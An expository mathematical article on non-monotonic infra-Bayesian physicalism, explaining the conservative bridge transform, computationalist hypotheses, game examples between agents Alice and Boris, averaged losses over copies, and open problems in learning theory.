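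Kosoy and Appel's last response was to endorse the principle's consequences. On this view, Boris is making a mistake by opposing Alice, and wouldn't oppose her if he were fully rational. This is consistent as a claim about what agents should want, but it gives false predictions about any contest in which Boris hasn't been persuaded. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the monotonicity requirement as the original theory's biggest limitation and changes the definitions to remove it.

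## Removing the requirement with a different bridge transform

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which lets agents like Boris keep the preferences they started with. He credits Kosoy with all the mathematics and traces the new definitions to a note in her shortform. The basic idea, which Kosoy and Appel had listed in 2021, is to keep only the maximal points of the bridge transform, where the universe runs as little as possible. They had set it aside because they expected it to damage learning.

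The liberal transform treats every program as possibly running. In Kosoy's informal description, the new "conservative" transform assumes that a program doesn't run unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must.

### Computationalist hypotheses

Because a physicalist loss is a function of pairs $(y,\alpha)$, the agent ultimately needs a belief about these pairs. Ogren first defines which beliefs are acceptable, without mentioning physics. Let $\tau_s$ be the substitution used in the liberal transform, which replaces $y$ by $s(y)$ in every pair and deletes the mass wherever $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution $\Lambda$ over pairs that meets two conditions:

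1. $\Lambda$ gives mass only to pairs in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$.
2. If $\theta$ is in $\Lambda$, then $\tau_s\theta$ is in $\Lambda$ for every rule $s$.

These mirror the support and substitution conditions of the liberal transform. The table applies the definition to four beliefs about a program $p$ that outputs 0 or 1. In each case, $\Lambda$ contains every contribution on the listed pairs.

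| Pairs held possible | Meaning | Computationalist hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\{0\})$ and $(1,\{1\})$ | $p$ runs, and its output is unknown | yes |
| $(0,\{0\})$ | $p$ runs and outputs 0 | yes |
| $(0,\{0,1\})$ and $(1,\{0,1\})$ | $p$ doesn't run | yes |
| $(0,\{0,1\})$ | $p$ doesn't run, but the agent knows that its output is 0 | no |

Boris needs the belief in the third row. The liberal transform can't produce that belief because it always adds the two pairs in which $p$ runs.

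Ogren also proves that combining computationalist hypotheses in the usual ways, by intersection, convex hull or weighted mixture, gives another computationalist hypothesis. A modeller can therefore pool what two players know, or give one player a prior over several hypotheses, without checking that the result still meets the definition. Ogren regards these properties as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

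### Building the conservative transform

Most modellers will start from a belief $\Theta$ about computations and physics, so they need a way to turn it into a computationalist hypothesis. The construction compares contributions by how much computation they involve. One contribution is higher than another if we can get from the lower to the higher by adding mass, or by moving mass from a triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ to a triple $(y,\alpha',x)$ with a larger $\alpha'$. The conservative transform then takes four steps:

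1. Compute the liberal transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$.
2. Keep only its maximal contributions, those with no other contribution above them.
3. Apply $\tau_s$ to each of these for every rule $s$, and add the results.
4. Take the closed convex hull, and add every smaller contribution, so that the result is an ultracontribution.

The second step matters most. For the unreliable lamp, the liberal transform allowed $p$ not to run with any probability up to 0.5. With a maximal contribution, this probability is exactly 0.5.

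The third step makes no difference for this lamp, but it can matter if a program has more than two outputs. Suppose a lamp is always green if the output is 1, and is green half the time if the output is 2 or 3. If the output is 1, one maximal contribution puts half the mass on $\alpha=\{1,2\}$ and half on $\alpha=\{1,3\}$. If we replace the output by 2, only the first half remains, and it describes a green lamp that rules out output 3. This isn't maximal, because a green lamp with output 2 is compatible with all three outputs. The second condition in the definition still requires this remaining half, so the third step must add it back. "As little computation as possible" is therefore only approximately true of the conservative transform.

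Three propositions connect the transform to the definition. Proposition 1 gives another test for a computationalist hypothesis. We treat the manifest facts as if they were the physical state, apply the liberal transform, and check that it still allows the world to reveal exactly those facts. In symbols, for any $\Lambda$ that meets the first condition,

$$\Lambda\text{ is a computationalist hypothesis}\iff \{(y,\alpha)\mapsto(y,\alpha,\alpha)\}_*\,\Lambda\subseteq\mathrm{Br}(\Lambda),$$

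where the star means that we move the mass of each contribution along the map. This is the form in which Kosoy first stated the idea. She gives a rough reading of it: if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither.

By Proposition 2, dropping the physical state from the conservative transform of any belief leaves a computationalist hypothesis. So an agent that uses the transform is never certain of an output that nothing has computed.

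Proposition 3 states that if we start from a computationalist hypothesis and again treat its manifest facts as the physical state, the conservative transform returns the same hypothesis. Every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which certain programs don't run, is therefore the transform of some belief about physics. The liberal transform would instead return the hypothesis along with every version of it that involves more computation.

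### Alice and Boris again

The monotone correction, which made Boris indifferent, relied on the agent's belief being closed under adding computations. The conservative transform doesn't have this property, so there is no reason to correct a loss. If Alice's loss $L$ is never above $c$, her opponent can have the loss $c-L$ and act on it.

| Lamp | Alice, either transform | Boris, liberal | Boris, conservative |
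|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output of $p$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always dark | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the conservative transform, Boris has a reason to cut the wire between $p$ and the lamp, and the two players' evaluations add up to 1 in every row.

The evaluations don't always add up to 1. Suppose neither player knows whether the lamp is connected. Their belief allows the pairs (0, green) and (1, red), in which $p$ runs, and the pairs (0, dark) and (1, dark), in which it doesn't. The conservative transform keeps both possibilities, because it compares only triples with the same physical state. Alice's worst case is that the lamp is dark and Boris's is that it is lit, so each has a worst-case loss of 1. As in the chess endgame, both would accept a compromise that gave each a certain loss of 0.5.

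The different transform helps Boris only if he also has no probabilities for the output. Kosoy told a reader that if an agent has ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the bridge transform degenerates and more or less all programs are always running. Suppose the lamp is dark and Boris thinks the two outputs are equally likely. If $p$ certainly didn't run, the substitution condition would let us move all the mass to output 1, but his belief gives that output a probability of only one half. So $p$ runs in every contribution with total mass 1, and his worst-case loss is 1 under either transform.

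### Matching pennies with something at stake

Under the monotonicity principle, Alice and Boris could play matching pennies only if neither cared whether the game took place. We can now build a version in which they do care. Each player's code outputs a bit, and a machine compares the two. If the bits match, the machine runs $p$ and displays its output on a screen, which otherwise stays blank. Alice wants $p$ to run and Boris doesn't.

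Write a computational universe as three digits, for Alice's bit, Boris's bit and the output of $p$. The conservative transform gives these manifest facts:

| Screen | Manifest facts $\alpha$ | Does $p$ run? | Alice's loss | Boris's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\{000,110\}$ | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $\{001,111\}$ | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Blank | $\{010,011,100,101\}$ | no | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, every member of $\alpha$ has the same last digit, so $p$ runs. In the last row, both values occur. Alice therefore wins if the bits match, and Boris wins if they differ. Under the liberal transform, Boris's worst-case loss would be 1 even with a blank screen, so he would have no reason to prefer either bit.

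With deterministic policies, each player can only guarantee a loss of at most 1. The physical hypothesis can include a fair coin for each player that the other can't see. If both players let their coins choose, each has a worst-case expected loss of 1/2, as in the ordinary game. But Boris would rather unplug the machine than play, because that guarantees him a loss of 0.

Proposition 4 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* limits which games of this kind a modeller can build. If $p$ runs exactly when some fact about outputs holds, the physical world must reveal whether that fact holds. Otherwise some $\alpha$ would contain one universe where it holds and another where it doesn't. By the second condition, the agent would have to consider both universes possible with that same $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ alone settles whether $p$ runs, so $p$ couldn't run in only one of them. The players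 therefore can't arrange for $p$ to run if and only if the billionth binary digit of pi is 1 unless something computes that digit. The table meets the requirement because each $\alpha$ contains only universes where the bits match or only universes where they differ, though it never reveals the bits themselves.

### Losses over several copies

The original recipe for a selfish loss counted only the agent's best-off copy. Ogren points out that without monotonicity a selfish agent can weigh its copies in many other ways. (He writes that the principle had limited selfish agents to caring about their best-off copy, which is a little too strong, since a loss that adds up benefits from several programs can also obey it.)

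An average is one natural choice. Let $X$ be the set of distinct complete lives that the universe runs for an agent, and let

$$L_{\text{avg}}(y,\alpha)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{d\in X}L(d),$$

with a loss of 0.5 if $X$ is empty. This violates the monotonicity principle, because adding a bad life can raise the average. In the one-match game, where a life has a loss of 0 if it ends in a win and 1 if it ends in a defeat, it gives the following losses.

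| What the universe runs | A's loss | B's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match that A wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A match that B wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both results | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the players counted only their best-off copies, the last two rows added up to 0 and 2 and the players agreed about both, but now they disagree about every row. Adding a second room that announces the opposite result raises A's expected loss from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers B's from 0.8 to 0.5. B would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 0.3 to build this room, and A would accept as much to prevent it.

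Extra matches no longer weaken the conflict. Identical lives count only once, so an agent that wins some matches and loses others has a loss of 0.5, regardless of the proportion it wins.

| Number of matches | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The game stays zero-sum, but each match added after the second helps the weaker player. A modeller who thought A should keep its advantage would need a loss that depends on how many times each result occurs, and a physicalist loss can't depend on the number of identical copies.

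The change also affects the players' threats. If B can switch the machine off before the result, and a life that stops early has a loss of 0.5, B switches it off, because a loss of 0.5 is better than 0.8. The players have nothing to bargain over, since any agreement better for one would be worse for the other.

The constant sum depends on two choices that the theory doesn't determine. The first is the loss each agent assigns to non-existence. Values of 0.3 and 0.7 would work as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but if each agent assigned a loss of 1, the last row would add up to 2 again. The second is how the lives are arranged. They must come in pairs, with a defeat for one player wherever the other wins. If the second room contains only a fresh copy of A, then A's loss is always 0.5 while B's is still 0 or 1, so the total is 0.5 or 1.5.

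Averaging also makes blackmail by simulation possible again. Suppose A has one copy with a loss of 0.3, and B threatens to create another with a loss of 0.9. Under the best-off rule, A could ignore this threat because its loss would stay at 0.3. With averaging, the second copy would raise A's loss to 0.6, so A would accept an extra loss of up to 0.3 to stop B from creating it.

On the other hand, an AI that represents Alice and Bob can now account for Bob's objection to Alice's private world. If the AI uses each user's average loss over the worlds that exist, the total loss is 4 for the shared world and 7 for the two private worlds. It therefore chooses the shared world, whereas an AI that counted only each user's best world preferred the private ones.

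### Learning can now add possibilities

Under the liberal transform, learning something can never raise an agent's worst-case expected loss. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows by counterexample that this can fail under the conservative transform. The counterexample needs only two computational universes and one physical state, so we can use the program $p$ and the dark lamp.

At first the agent knows nothing about the output, and its belief contains every contribution on (0, dark) and (1, dark). When it learns that the output is 0, only the contributions on (0, dark) remain.

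| What the agent knows | Pairs under the liberal transform | Pairs under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the output | $(0,\{0\})$, $(1,\{1\})$, $(0,\{0,1\})$, $(1,\{0,1\})$ | $(0,\{0,1\})$, $(1,\{0,1\})$ |
| The output is 0 | $(0,\{0\})$ | $(0,\{0\})$ |

In the liberal column, learning removes three of the four pairs. In the conservative column, it removes both pairs the agent considered possible and adds a new one. Boris's worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1.

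Partial knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the lamp is dark and Boris knows only that the probability of output 1 lies between $l$ and $u$. Let $m$ be the mass on $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the masses on $(0,\{0\})$ and $(1,\{1\})$. The substitution condition gives $m+r_1\le u$ when we replace every output by 1, and $m+r_0\le 1-l$ when we replace every output by 0. For a contribution of total mass 1, adding these inequalities gives $m\le u-l$. The conservative transform makes $m$ as large as possible, so Boris's worst-case loss is $1-(u-l)$.

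| Probability of output 1 | Boris's worst-case expected loss, conservative |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Exactly 0.375 | 1 |

Each belief in this table is a narrower version of the one above it and is worse for Boris, so an opponent could raise his loss just by giving him good statistics about $p$.

The first row may be more troubling than the others. The agent in Ogren's example starts out knowing nothing about any connection between computations and physics. He observes that the conservative transform turns this ignorance into confidence that no connection exists. An agent that knows nothing about a machine is then sure that the machine isn't running $p$.

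Describing physics in more detail can also add possibilities. In the machine with the dark lamp, $p$ counts as run if the belief includes the hidden memory cell, and as not run otherwise. Kosoy and Appel had expected both kinds of refinement to fail if they kept only the maximal points.

A modeller can repair some of these cases by including the agent's knowledge in the physical state from the start. For example, the possible states could be a dark lamp with nothing, a 0, or a 1 in Boris's memory. The conservative transform then counts $p$ as not run in the first state and as run in the other two. If Boris learns the output, he moves to a possibility that his earlier worst-case loss already took into account. This is a reasonable reading of the counterexample, because a record of the output is physical. But the repair only works for discoveries that the modeller has listed in advance, and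 nobody can list every memory cell that might exist at a level below the one that known physics describes.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning, because even with the new definitions an agent can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running. This limits the guarantees we can expect for agents like Boris. He can act on his belief that $p$ isn't running, but he can't test that belief, which comes from an assumption built into the transform.

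### Towards a theory of learning

The 2025 work doesn't settle whether Kosoy and Appel were right to expect damage to learning. Ogren calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in physicalism. When he wrote, there was no notion of regret for physicalist agents under which learning was possible, and so no regret bound. The bounds for imprecise bandits don't fill this gap because they apply to Cartesian agents.

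Not all of the older results about physicalism carry over. Several proofs in the paper on quantum mechanics use the monotonicity principle, and Ogren suggests redoing that work with the new definitions. He also proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Such a list might show that the conservative transform is the right one, or point to a better one.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", and in her shortform she proposes what learning should mean in it. She argues that an agent can't in general learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because some errors are irreversible, but that it can learn about mathematics if it has enough computing power. Her proposed agent therefore has three parts. A simulator runs computations on request, a learner chooses which ones to run and eventually writes a program, and a controller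 uses this program to act in the world.

The agent has a fixed belief about physics, written $\xi$. For each computational universe $y$, $\xi(y)$ describes which manifest facts are possible if $y$ is correct. The agent also has a set of rival hypotheses about mathematics, which it tests on the simulator. Kosoy calls a combination of these beliefs coherent if it meets the conditions for a computationalist hypothesis. One condition is that any $\alpha$ that contains both $y$ and $y'$ and is possible under $y$ must be equally possible under $y'$.

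For example, suppose a modeller writes that $p$ runs if its output is 1 and doesn't run if its output is 0. This isn't coherent, because $p$ not running would reveal its output. If $p$ doesn't run, $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$, so the modeller must also allow $\{0,1\}$ when the output is 1. Kosoy notes that there is always exactly one smallest way to enlarge $\xi$ to make it coherent. In this example, the enlarged belief is that $p$ doesn't run if its output is 0, and may or may not run if its output is 1. So a modeller can write down a rough belief about which programs run and repair it without first describing the lamps and wires.

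The proposed criterion compares the agent's total loss with that of the best policy, and requires the average shortfall to vanish as the agent gets more time to compute. The loss can depend on $\alpha$ in any way, so both Alice's loss and Boris's qualify. The agent may also randomise, which the 2021 policies couldn't do. Kosoy needs randomisation because an agent that tested its hypotheses on a predictable schedule could do badly if the computations behaved differently at exactly those times. Kosoy defines the criterion but doesn't prove that any algorithm satisfies it.

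An agent that objects to some computations may run them just by thinking about them. Ogren calls this "mindcrime", a term that usually refers to an AI simulating a suffering person in enough detail for the suffering to be real. A physicalist agent that dislikes such a computation has a reason to use rough heuristics instead of a full simulation. Too much caution could prevent it from learning, so he suggests that the agent might ignore whatever runs on one trusted computer. Kosoy's criterion makes a similar exception for the simulator.

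For Boris, this exception weakens the opposition that the conservative transform restored. If his learner runs $p$ on the simulator to see its output, the universe has run $p$ and Alice's loss falls to 0. Boris's training ignores that run, so he has no reason to avoid it. Alice would only need to make $p$ interesting enough for him to simulate.
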